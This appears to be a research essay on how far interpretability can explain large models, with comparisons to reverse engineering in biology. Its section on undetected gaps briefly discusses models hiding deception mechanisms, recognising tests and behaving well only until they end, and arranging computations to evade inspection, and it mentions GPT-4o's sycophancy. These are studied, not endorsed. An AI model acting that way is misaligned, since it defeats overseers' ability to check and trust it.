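Potts regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the dispute. That view was reasonable in October, when the claims about language models were based on preliminary audits. The November papers provide stronger evidence that neurons are readable, but they don't independently confirm the 90% figure.

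Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because labeling a neuron is only the first step in explaining it. The 1.6 million neurons in Qwen3-32B form about 1.3 trillion pairs in different layers. The neurons in most pairs probably have almost no effect on each other, but tracing just 0.01% of the pairs would still mean tracing 130 million. Coverage of InceptionV1 also looked far lower when measured by weights than by neurons.

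Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture much. He also objects that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely. Readable neurons would remove only some of the reasons Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had for turning away from ambitious reverse engineering. Self-repair, for instance, would still confound experiments. Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

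The choice of test documents is another weak point. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that people want interpretability largely to explain and predict unexpected behaviour. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail on the unusual inputs that cause such behaviour. testingthewaters suggests testing on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens known to make models behave oddly, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The author also proposes that an explanation should tell us more about the model's behaviour than we could learn by reading the prompt. For example, the label "Colorado" on an article about Denver would not meet this standard.

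Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells interpretability and benefits if customers and investors believe that models are readable. But it had already built a product on sparse autoencoders, and the new findings make that approach look worse. Outside evidence is more reassuring than guesses about motives, and Arora and colleagues, from Stanford and the nonprofit Transluce, published before the essay appeared. Shone and Dunlap are less independent than they may seem, because Anthropic has invested in Goodfire.

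Méloux and colleagues cite a study in which groups of brain researchers reached different results from the same data and question. Several interpretability teams could run a similar check by labelling the same mix of randomly sampled neurons and random directions without seeing one another's answers. If they agreed on the neurons but not on the random directions, Goodfire's interests would matter much less.

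### More neurons in larger models

The 2.9% result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models needs to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed rose.

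| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

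These results are weak evidence against Cammarata's main claim, because a network could use more neurons and each could still have a clear function. They are better evidence that the task grows with the model, though more slowly than the number of parameters. A complete list of the neurons that matter for one token in the largest Gemma model would have 286,000 entries. Nobody could take that in, even if every entry had a perfect label, so researchers would also need shorter descriptions of what groups of neurons do together.

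Other findings in the post bear on Goodfire's experiment. The model Goodfire tested has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%), or about 18% of all active neurons when the shared expert is included. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same limit, which is still a small share.

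The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sent an expert only text about cooking, every neuron in that expert would seem to specialise in cooking. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a general-purpose clustering method sorted the tokens, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, whose choice of expert depends less on the token. Routing can't explain the 90% for Qwen3-32B, which has no router.

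### Did the reversal need people, tools, models or a second look?

The reversal took very few people, so a shortage of people was not what had kept neurons unreadable, and the reversal is not evidence of neglect. The papers by Arora, Tigges, Shone and their co-authors have 11 authors in total, including Cammarata. If each had worked full-time on this for a year, that would be about 1% of the field's roughly thousand researcher-years.

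Better tools clearly helped. Agents can now run experiments on far more neurons than a human team could study, and the Jacobian lens did not exist in 2023. Some of the methods also came out of the work on dictionaries, which gave researchers practice in labelling parts automatically and tracing their effects. If tools made the difference, researchers in 2023 could hardly have done much better, because the problem was difficult with the tools they had.

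Better models may have mattered too. In 2023, Anthropic's rater could see how each neuron affected the output and still couldn't form a hypothesis about the median neuron, so the habit of looking only at inputs can't explain the neurons' low score. Perhaps the neurons of a one-layer model really are muddled, and the score was accurate for that model but unrepresentative of others. In that case, the mistake was to generalise from a toy model, and researchers who waited for better networks would have had an easier job.

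The clearest case for re-examining earlier work comes from vision. In 2019, the team studying the circuit that introduced superposition could have checked whether any later neuron recovered the car signal, without more people or a newer model. Much later work was misdirected because it relied on an interpretation that nobody had tested properly.

For language models, researchers could distinguish between most of these explanations by applying the 2026 methods to GPT-2 XL and the 2023 procedure to Qwen3-32B. If the new methods show that most of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main job, the neurons were readable all along, and the problem was the old tools or how people used them. If few do, neurons in newer models have become easier to read. A random sample of a hundred neurons would be enough to tell 2% from 90%.

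We can also put a rough upper limit on how much work the field wasted on the wrong unit. Sparse autoencoders were most popular in 2024 and 2025. By the earlier estimate, those two years account for 250 of the 450 researcher-years worked by the end of 2025. If half of that work went into sparse autoencoders and was entirely wasted, 325 useful researcher-years would remain, or 72% of the total. Even if all of it did and was wasted, 200 would remain, a reduction by a factor of only 2.25.

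A loss of that size is too small to explain why we have no full account of any large model, unless work on neurons would have sped up everything after it. Cammarata expects something like that speedup from what he calls "rapid normal science on the network itself". So far, the evidence for it is mostly better labels, plus some early success with steering and auditing. Anthropic's interpretability team hasn't made the idea its main programme, but Lindsey announced the team's change of priorities only ten days after Shone and Dunlap published their results.

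## Which obstacles would remain however many people worked on them?

Readable neurons would make it easier to start on a complete explanation of a large model, but wouldn't guarantee that anyone could finish it. Critics and theorists have given several reasons why a field of any size might fail. The explanation could be too long to grasp or too hard to find, several rival explanations could fit equally well, or there could be gaps that nobody can detect. These arguments lead to two firm limits. No person could hold a full account of a large model in mind, and nobody could show just by looking inside such a model that it contains nothing dangerous. The other difficulties mostly make full explanation take more work.

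### An explanation too long to grasp

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott set out the compression argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. The weights that give a leading model its abilities fill terabytes.
2. People want an explanation short enough to grasp and work with, which means about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
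3. If a kilobyte could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have made the model itself far smaller.
4. So a faithful explanation of the whole model is probably too long for anyone to grasp.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point in 2018. He said that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

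A counting argument partly supports the third step. A file of n bits can take 2ⁿ forms, but there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ files that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one file in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. But nearly all of those files are random, and a trained network isn't. InceptionV1's curve circuit, for example, was regular enough for a short program to generate a working copy, though the copy couldn't handle different colours and textures. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect this kind of loss, arguing that compression discards edge cases, where the risks often are.

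The kilobyte limit is the weakest premise. If researchers wrote 20 words about each of the 3.2 million poles in Qwen3-32B, the resulting 64 million words would take about 4,300 hours to read at 250 words a minute, or 2.4 researcher-years. Describing 130 million connections at the same length would add 96 researcher-years of reading. Nobody could keep all this in mind, but researchers could look up the parts they needed, as people do with an encyclopedia.

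Most sciences also explain selectively. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere. They recommend representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons rather than working upwards from single neurons and circuits. So they start from intrinsic difficulty, but much of their argument is that researchers have misdirected their effort.

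Selective explanations can be fragile, however. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. After months of work, the researchers had identified parts of the model that seemed responsible for one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers the sceptics by comparing neural networks with living things. Potts argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than biological systems, and biologists seem undaunted. Potts is right that researchers have unusually good access, since they can read every weight and repeat any experiment exactly. But people didn't design the mechanisms that training produced, and good access doesn't shorten the explanation.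 Potts's reply is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim about length.

### Circuits that are hard to find

Explaining a single behaviour requires much less text, but researchers have to find the circuit first. A network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need 40 trillion years to test them all. With ten times as many computers, researchers could search a network with only three more neurons in the same time.

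A clever method might avoid testing every subset. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies whether such a method could exist. One problem it considers is whether a network contains a circuit, within a given size limit, that gives the same output as the whole network on one given input. The paper proves that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed circuit quickly, but a fast method that always found the answer would also solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

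The theorem covers multilayer perceptrons, plain layered networks that also form part of a language model. It assumes that the network can have any weights and that the answer must always be correct. The problem is hard even for shallow networks, and finding a circuit that works on every possible input is harder still.

Some hardness results in computer science depend on an assumption that has now been refuted, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on/off switches satisfies a list of conditions that each mention three switches. According to ETH, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. OpenAI refuted this in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time eventually grows more slowly.

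The theorem about circuits doesn't depend on ETH, because an NP-complete problem is hard as long as P ≠ NP. Other results by Adolfi and colleagues rely on a different assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], which concerns problems that might become easy when one quantity, k, is small. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, a method that takes about 2ᵏ × n steps needs about a million, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs 10³⁰. The assumption implies that some problems have no method of the first kind. The refutation doesn't disprove this assumption, and Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses it to recover some of the limits that researchers had derived from ETH.

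Even a bound that did rest on ETH could still be true, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). He adds that the new algorithm gives nothing new for some other hard problems, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. The algorithm wouldn't help in practice either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than the about 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

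A better reason for optimism is that these theorems describe the worst case. To prove that a problem is hard, theorists construct networks that encode difficult puzzles, and training may never produce such networks. 3-SAT is NP-complete too, but engineers routinely solve large practical instances with a method called CDCL, which uses each failed attempt to rule out others. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that we are running out of real-world problems that we would still need P = NP to solve.

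Researchers can also ask more modest questions, some of which Adolfi and colleagues proved have fast solutions. For instance, researchers can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the change has at least one neuron it needs, though it may also contain many useless ones. Wang and colleagues found a useful circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" without proving that it was the smallest possible. Others still want proofs, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

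Computational hardness is therefore more of an obstacle to guaranteeing an explanation than to finding one. It would be a serious obstacle if trained networks resembled the theorists' worst cases, but nobody has shown that they do.

### Several explanations for one network

A search can also succeed too often. Consider a network that must say whether two switches, x₁ and x₂, are in different positions, where each is 0 or 1. It has four neurons:

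- A = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- B = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- C = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- D = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network adds up A + B + C − 2D and answers "different" if the total is above 0.5.

| x₁, x₂ | A | B | C | D | A + B | C − 2D | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

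One researcher deletes neurons C and D, sees that every answer is still right, and concludes that the network checks whether either switch is on without the other. Another deletes A and B instead, with the same result, and concludes that the network counts the switches that are on and cancels the count if both are on. Each has found a perfect circuit of two neurons, and six of the 16 possible subsets of the neurons give the right answer on all four inputs.

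In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network trained on this same task contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and two rival algorithms both fitted it. Larger networks allowed even more explanations. More researchers would have found the 85 circuits sooner, but each circuit would still have explained the network's behaviour equally well.

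More varied tests can eliminate some rival explanations. If somebody sets both switches in the example halfway, at 0.5, then A, B and D are 0 and C is 1, so the network outputs "different". The first researcher's circuit outputs "same", so it fails, while the second researcher's circuit still matches the network. The ambiguity appears when people ask for a description simpler than the network. The weights themselves are unambiguous, and a full description would list all four neurons and explain that the network does the job in two ways and adds the results.

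The problem gets worse when the method for matching a network to an algorithm is very flexible. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of such matching, called causal abstraction, which treats an explanation as a faithful simplification of the network. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The researcher then tests the proposal by copying some activations from one run into another and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

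Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the map between them can be. They also matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task, with 100% accuracy on the copying test, although these models couldn't do the task. A powerful enough map can work out the answers itself. If each sentence produces a different pattern of activations, the map can learn which pattern goes with which answer.

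Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which use weighted sums. That works if networks store features as directions, but the test then assumes that they do. Sutter and colleagues say that without the restriction there is no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy.

Steering vectors, the directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, have a similar problem. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that very different directions can have nearly the same effect. But the paper also shows that researchers can recover a unique direction under further assumptions, for example that only a few components are active or that the direction must work in several settings.

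So more effort won't single out one explanation if the standard allows many, but a better standard might. Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field still has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and they propose a way to decide whether two models share an interpretation. Uniqueness may not always matter, either. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation could be good enough for practical purposes if it predicts what the network will do and shows how to change it. Either explanation of the two-switch network would do for somebody who never sets a switch halfway.

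### Gaps that nobody can rule out

Practical standards are harder to accept when one missed mechanism could be disastrous. In 2025 Nanda, who had once thought otherwise, argued that interpretability probably won't provide highly reliable safeguards against systems much more capable than people. He loosely suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

Nanda points out that today's tools miss things. It is hard to measure how much they miss because nobody has an independent record of what a model contains. Calling a model safe on the basis of its internals requires claiming that it contains no harmful mechanism. Failing to find one is weak evidence for that claim, and Nanda asks whether strong evidence would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

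The percentage of neurons explained can't show on its own whether researchers have missed a mechanism for deceiving people. Suppose they correctly explained 99% of the 1.6 million neurons in Qwen3-32B, leaving 16,000, and the mechanism used ten neurons. If the unexplained neurons were a random sample, the chance that all ten were among them would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. But they would be the neurons that were hardest to explain, not a random sample. Nanda thinks models have some clean structure and a long, messy tail of odd rules and half-learned behaviours. If the mechanism was in that tail, 99% coverage could miss it completely. He guesses that abilities as important as deception belong to the clean part, but he isn't sure.

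Researchers can also be wrong about neurons they think they understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which the sentences that most activated one neuron had a clear pattern. The pattern vanished when the researchers used a different dataset. Researchers can't test every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²³⁵ different texts of 50 tokens. A very capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that researchers can't read them with the available tools.

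The best reply is that every other method has similar gaps. A model can recognise a test and behave well only until it ends, so good behaviour doesn't prove that a model is safe either. Nanda concludes that companies should combine imperfect methods. Three checks that each miss 10% of problems will together miss only 0.1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they all miss the same problems. A check that examines activations could therefore be worth having even if it is no more accurate than a behavioural test, provided it makes different mistakes.

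Finding a fault is also much easier than proving that there are none. Potts conceded in August 2025 that he still had no success story in which interpretability had made AI safer. For example, people noticed from its behavior that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become extremely sycophantic, and as far as the public knows, they fixed it without finding a circuit. There have been some successes since then, such as tracing the unexpected Russian answers of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to faulty training data. But in that case researchers were investigating a known symptom, not trying to certify that the model had no other faults.

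### Networks designed to be understood

All these arguments are about explaining a network that already exists, but engineers can also train networks that are easier to explain. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

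One of their tasks was to close a quoted string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the circuit they found, one neuron detects quotation marks and another registers which kind they are. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model predicts the closing mark. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss.

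A sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, its sparse equivalent would cost $10 billion to $100 billion and be far more expensive to run. A company with a fixed budget would have to accept a much weaker model. Larger sparse models offered a better compromise between ability and simplicity, but the ones the researchers studied were far smaller than commercial models.

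Even so, the experiment shows that some of the tangle comes from how people train networks and that the task doesn't require it. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests the same, and it needed only ordinary architectural improvements. The sacrifice needed to make a network readable may therefore depend a lot on the method.

Designing models to be easier to interpret can't remove every obstacle. A complete account of a sparse model that stored a million facts would still be long. Explaining a sparse model also doesn't explain the ordinary model a company sells, unless researchers can show that the two work the same way.

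### Barriers and prices

| Obstacle | What it rules out | What more effort can still achieve | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One person grasping the whole explanation | A larger catalogue, roughly in proportion to the work | Simpler models and good summaries |
| Search | A fast method that always finds a small circuit, if P ≠ NP | Useful circuits without a guarantee | Trained networks that avoid the worst cases |
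| Rival explanations | Choosing one by its fit alone | Tests that eliminate some rivals | Stricter standards for an explanation |
| Undetected gaps | Proof by inspection that nothing harmful is there | Fewer missed problems | Other checks that make different mistakes |

None of the obstacles in the table rules out Olah's original ambition of replacing a network with readable code that is just as accurate. The code could be very long, and it wouldn't have to be the shortest possible program or the only correct one. People could measure its accuracy without proving it was perfect on every input.

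These arguments don't establish how much work such a replacement would take. More labour can overcome the length of the code, because different people can describe different neurons at the same time. But the parts also have to work together, and even the best GPT-4 dictionary left a large gap in performance when it replaced just one layer. If the last part of that gap comes from millions of unrelated special cases, closing it could take far more work than everything before it.

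## How far has biology got in reverse engineering living systems?

Biologists have spent much longer than interpretability researchers trying to explain systems that nobody designed, and they have had far more people and money. How quickly they succeed has depended little on how many parts a system has. A few laboratories worked out the genetic code in about five years, but forty years after the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons was published, nobody can explain how those neurons produce everything the worm does.

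### A worm with 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. It crawls, searches for food, mates, sleeps, and learns to avoid smells it associates with harm. In 1986 John White and colleagues in Sydney Brenner's group at Cambridge published the worm's connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The map includes about 5,000 chemical synapses, junctions where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next.

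The work took 15 years. The group's computer had too little memory (64 kilobytes), so the researchers traced each neuron through printed microscope images with coloured pens. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates the cost at $16,500 per neuron in 2025 prices, or about $5 million for the whole animal.

Attempts to turn the map into a working model began in the 1990s and mostly stalled. In 2004 a Japanese team simulated a worm that responded to a poke on the head, but they had used machine learning to fill in electrical properties nobody had measured. In 2011 David Dalrymple was planning to stimulate a living worm's neurons with light many thousands of times. He wrote that year that he would be extremely surprised if the problem was still open in 2020, but he gave up the project a year later, according to Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate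 nematode brains*.

Simulating the worm *C. elegans* was still an open problem in 2026. OpenWorm, a volunteer project started in 2011, lists as a milestone a run that connects all 302 neurons to a simulated body for 15 milliseconds of movement. A real worm takes about a second to complete one bend. OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026) sets a target of movement within 15% of laboratory measurements. A Chinese model from 2024 steers towards food in a realistic zigzag, but it includes only 136 of the neurons, and its builders chose its synapses' properties by optimisation.

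The main gap is in the data. A connectome shows where the synapses are but not how strong they are or how quickly they act. For decades, researchers could measure these properties only by placing electrodes on about three neurons at a time. They can now make neurons glow when active and film about 150 of them in a moving worm, although only 1.7 times a second and for 16 minutes. In 2023 another team stimulated neurons one by one and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age.

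One study gives a rare estimate of what more data would achieve. It trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms to forecast the activity of the worms' neurons, and the forecasts held for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds. In the type of network that improved fastest, each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. Forecasting two minutes ahead, or 180 steps, is nine times as far and would take almost five doublings (1.57⁴·⁹ ≈ 9), or about 8,400 worms. At 16 minutes each, the recordings would last 2,240 hours. Preparing the animals and processing the images would take much longer, but a well-funded project could do it. The resulting network would forecast the neurons' activity without explaining it, so somebody would still have to interpret the network.

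The worm is therefore weaker evidence that reverse engineering is intrinsically hard than its fame suggests. Many biologists study it, but few have tried to model the whole animal. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating any animal's brain. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for years, argued in 2021 for a dedicated institute to bring together the different kinds of experts. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, an essay by neuroscientists, also argues that the existing recordings are too small for a model of the whole worm.

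The Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate the human brain, had much more money. In 2013 the neuroscientist Henry Markram secured about 1 billion euros for it from the European Union. At 100,000 euros per researcher-year, that would pay for 10,000 researcher-years, ten times the estimate for the whole history of interpretability. The project didn't reach its goals, which Asterisk describes as both vague and ambitious. Nobody had yet simulated a worm, so it is hard to see how a larger budget would have helped.

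### Many mechanisms for one rhythm

Crabs and lobsters have a group of about 30 neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, that moves the stomach muscles. It keeps producing its rhythms after researchers move it to a dish, and each neuron is large enough to identify and record from. Eve Marder, now at Brandeis University, began working on it in the 1970s, and several other laboratories have studied it for as long. They have mapped the connections, identified the transmitters, and worked out how the main rhythm arises.

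In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder asked how precisely the ganglion's properties have to be set. They built a simplified model of the circuit for one rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire in a fixed order about once a second. Then they simulated more than 20 million versions with different synapse strengths and different mixtures of the channels that let electric charge into each cell. About 450,000 versions, or 2%, produced a rhythm like the real one, and some of these had very different settings. This agreed with measurements in crabs, where the same neuron can have two to four times as many channels of one kind in one animal as in another.

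This makes averages misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rhythm requires the strengths of two channels to multiply to 4. One crab has strengths of 1 and 4, and another has 4 and 1. Averaging them gives 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25, so a model built from the averages would have no rhythm even though both crabs do. Marder's group also found that ganglia with similar rhythms at normal temperatures can break down in different ways when heated. After half a century of work, researchers can explain how the circuit can produce its rhythm, but they can't predict what a particular crab's ganglion will do under stress.

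Neural networks probably have the same property, because two training runs can solve the same task with different weights. But researchers can read the weights of the network they are studying, so they don't need to average over several networks. When a company releases a new model, however, some of the old explanations may no longer apply.

### Cells with a complete parts list

A worm's connectome leaves out most of what a simulation needs. A genome is closer to a full parts list, and biologists can read its whole sequence and delete any gene.

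In 2016 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported a bacterium, JCVI-syn3.0, with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow by itself in the laboratory. The team had first tried to design such a genome from existing biological knowledge, but the design failed. The team then disrupted genes at random to see which ones the cell could live without. The results were misleading at first because some pairs of genes do the same essential job, so the cell survives losing either gene but not both. Language models can similarly compensate when researchers remove one of their attention heads.

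The team did not know exactly what 149 of the 473 genes (32%) do. It could name a general type of activity for 84 of them, such as moving something across the membrane, but not for the other 65. So the team had rebuilt a living cell, one test of successful reverse engineering, without being able to explain about a third of its genes.

Progress since then has been fairly quick. By 2019 researchers had reduced the number of genes with unclear functions to about 90, in a slightly larger version with 493 genes. In 2021 another group found that seven genes restore normal cell division, and that four of them encode membrane proteins of unknown function. A group at the University of Illinois has built increasingly complete simulations of the cell, and in 2025 it described one that simulates a full cycle of growth and division, which takes about 100 simulated minutes. A few laboratories did all this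 in nine years, which suggests that modest effort can explain much of a small system when researchers have full access to its parts, though the last unexplained genes are likely to be the hardest.

Biologists have put much more work into *Escherichia coli*, a larger system. This gut bacterium has been biology's standard microbe since the 1940s, and hundreds of thousands of papers mention it. When scientists sequenced its genome in 1997, 38% of its roughly 4,300 protein-coding genes had no assigned function. In 2019 a group at the University of California, San Diego, found that 1,600 of 4,623 genes, or 35%, had no experimental evidence of function.

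The 1997 and 2019 figures make progress look slower than it was, because the 2019 standard was stricter. In 1997 a gene could be labelled because it resembled a known gene in another species, whereas the 2019 count required an experiment. Only 111 genes had no evidence of any kind, so very little of the genome is a complete blank by the looser standard. Vision researchers face the same problem when they compare labelled neurons with neurons whose mechanisms they have traced.

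Some of the remaining gap exists because researchers neglect certain genes, even though the field is crowded. They tend to study genes that others already study, since those come with tools, colleagues and a case for a grant. But many of the neglected genes also have no noticeable effect in the warm, sugar-rich cultures that laboratories usually use, and may matter only in conditions that nobody has tested. More laboratories using the same cultures would not find out what those genes do.

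### The wiring of a fly

The fruit fly *Drosophila* has about 500 times as many neurons as the worm. Software can trace these neurons through the images, and people correct its mistakes. Before that was possible, mapping them seemed to require a huge workforce. The table's figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues and, for the two newest maps, from 许's *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (2026) and 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026).

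| Fly map | Year | Neurons | Human labour | Labour per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample traced by hand | 2018 | 120 | 0.7 researcher-years | 11.2 hours |
| Part of a female brain | 2020 | 22,000 | 50–100 researcher-years | 4–8 hours |
| Whole female brain | 2024 | 139,255 | 33 researcher-years | 26 minutes |
| Male brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 | 44 researcher-years | 29 minutes |

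Mapping the whole female brain at the 2018 rate would have taken about 870 researcher-years, nearly as much work as has gone into interpretability in total. Automation reduced the work by a factor of 26. The male map still took ten years from start to finish, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map so far.

A map this detailed can predict a surprising amount. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne et al., 2024) describes a very simple simulation of 127,400 neurons. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses in the map, positive or negative depending on the transmitter, multiplied by a constant that is the same for the entire brain and was the only number the team had to fit.

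The team then simulated the activation of 106 types of neuron to predict which would make the fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with. The model predicted that 11 would. When the researchers activated the same types in living flies with light, 10 of the 11 worked, and so did four that the model had missed. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, though always guessing "no" would have been right about 87%, since only 14 types work. But a random choice of 11 types would have contained only one or two that work, so getting 10 is strong evidence that the model captured the circuit. The model's success also depended on the wiring. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, simulated sugar activated the feeding muscle's neuron in only one run out of 100, compared with every run on the real map.

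The model's simplifications limit what it can predict. The model correctly showed bitter tastes suppressing the response to sugar, but all its neurons are silent until something excites them, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own changes nothing downstream. It also omits the slower chemical signals that change how neurons behave, and one type of neuron that it wrongly predicted to be unimportant depends on those signals.

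In October 2026, a simulation of the fly's nerve cord produced the kind of explanation that interpretability researchers look for. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026) activated the simulated neurons that carry commands down from the brain and found the one that drove the legs most rhythmically. They then removed other neurons from the simulation until only a minimal circuit of three remained, two that excite and one that inhibits. Researchers had not previously known the structure of a walking circuit in any animal.

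Other groups are connecting the map to a simulated body. One team linked neurons to each of 96 leg muscles and to thousands of sensory bristles. When the team made the virtual fly turn, neurons descending from the brain showed patterns similar to those in living flies, 许 reports.

But a realistic body can make a meaningless model look good. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into commands for the fly's legs, and the fly walked realistically. Worms have no legs, so the wiring can't contain instructions for walking. Only the translator had learned anything, and Brunton and colleagues point out that randomly connected neurons would have worked equally well. Similarly, language models with random weights passed a test of whether they implement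 an algorithm when researchers allowed a powerful enough map between the model and the algorithm.

The fly demonstrations that became popular online in September 2026 mostly have this weakness. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked into a video of a virtual fly playing a rhythm game and found that its creator had trained the fly on a single track and made little use of what the fly saw. Mineault regards a full loop from the senses to movement, through an intact connectome, as an unsolved research problem. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) is more hopeful and suggests that scientists could re-create a small animal's brain function within several years. Similar forecasts about the worm were wrong, but those forecasters didn't have automated tracing or recordings from half the neurons.

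### Where one idea or more money worked fast

The genetic code is the table cells use to translate genes, which are written in four letters, into proteins, which are built from 20 amino acids. After the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, theorists spent years trying to deduce the table by reasoning. Francis Crick and two colleagues proposed the most elegant solution in 1957. They assumed that genes consist of three-letter words with no punctuation between them, and that a gene makes sense only when the cell starts reading at the right letter. That excludes AAA and the other three words with one repeated letter, because a run of As reads the same from any starting point. The other 60 words form 20 groups of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. A run of ACGs reads as CGAs or GACs if the cell starts at the wrong letter, so only one word in each group can have a meaning. This leaves 20 words,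 one for each amino acid.

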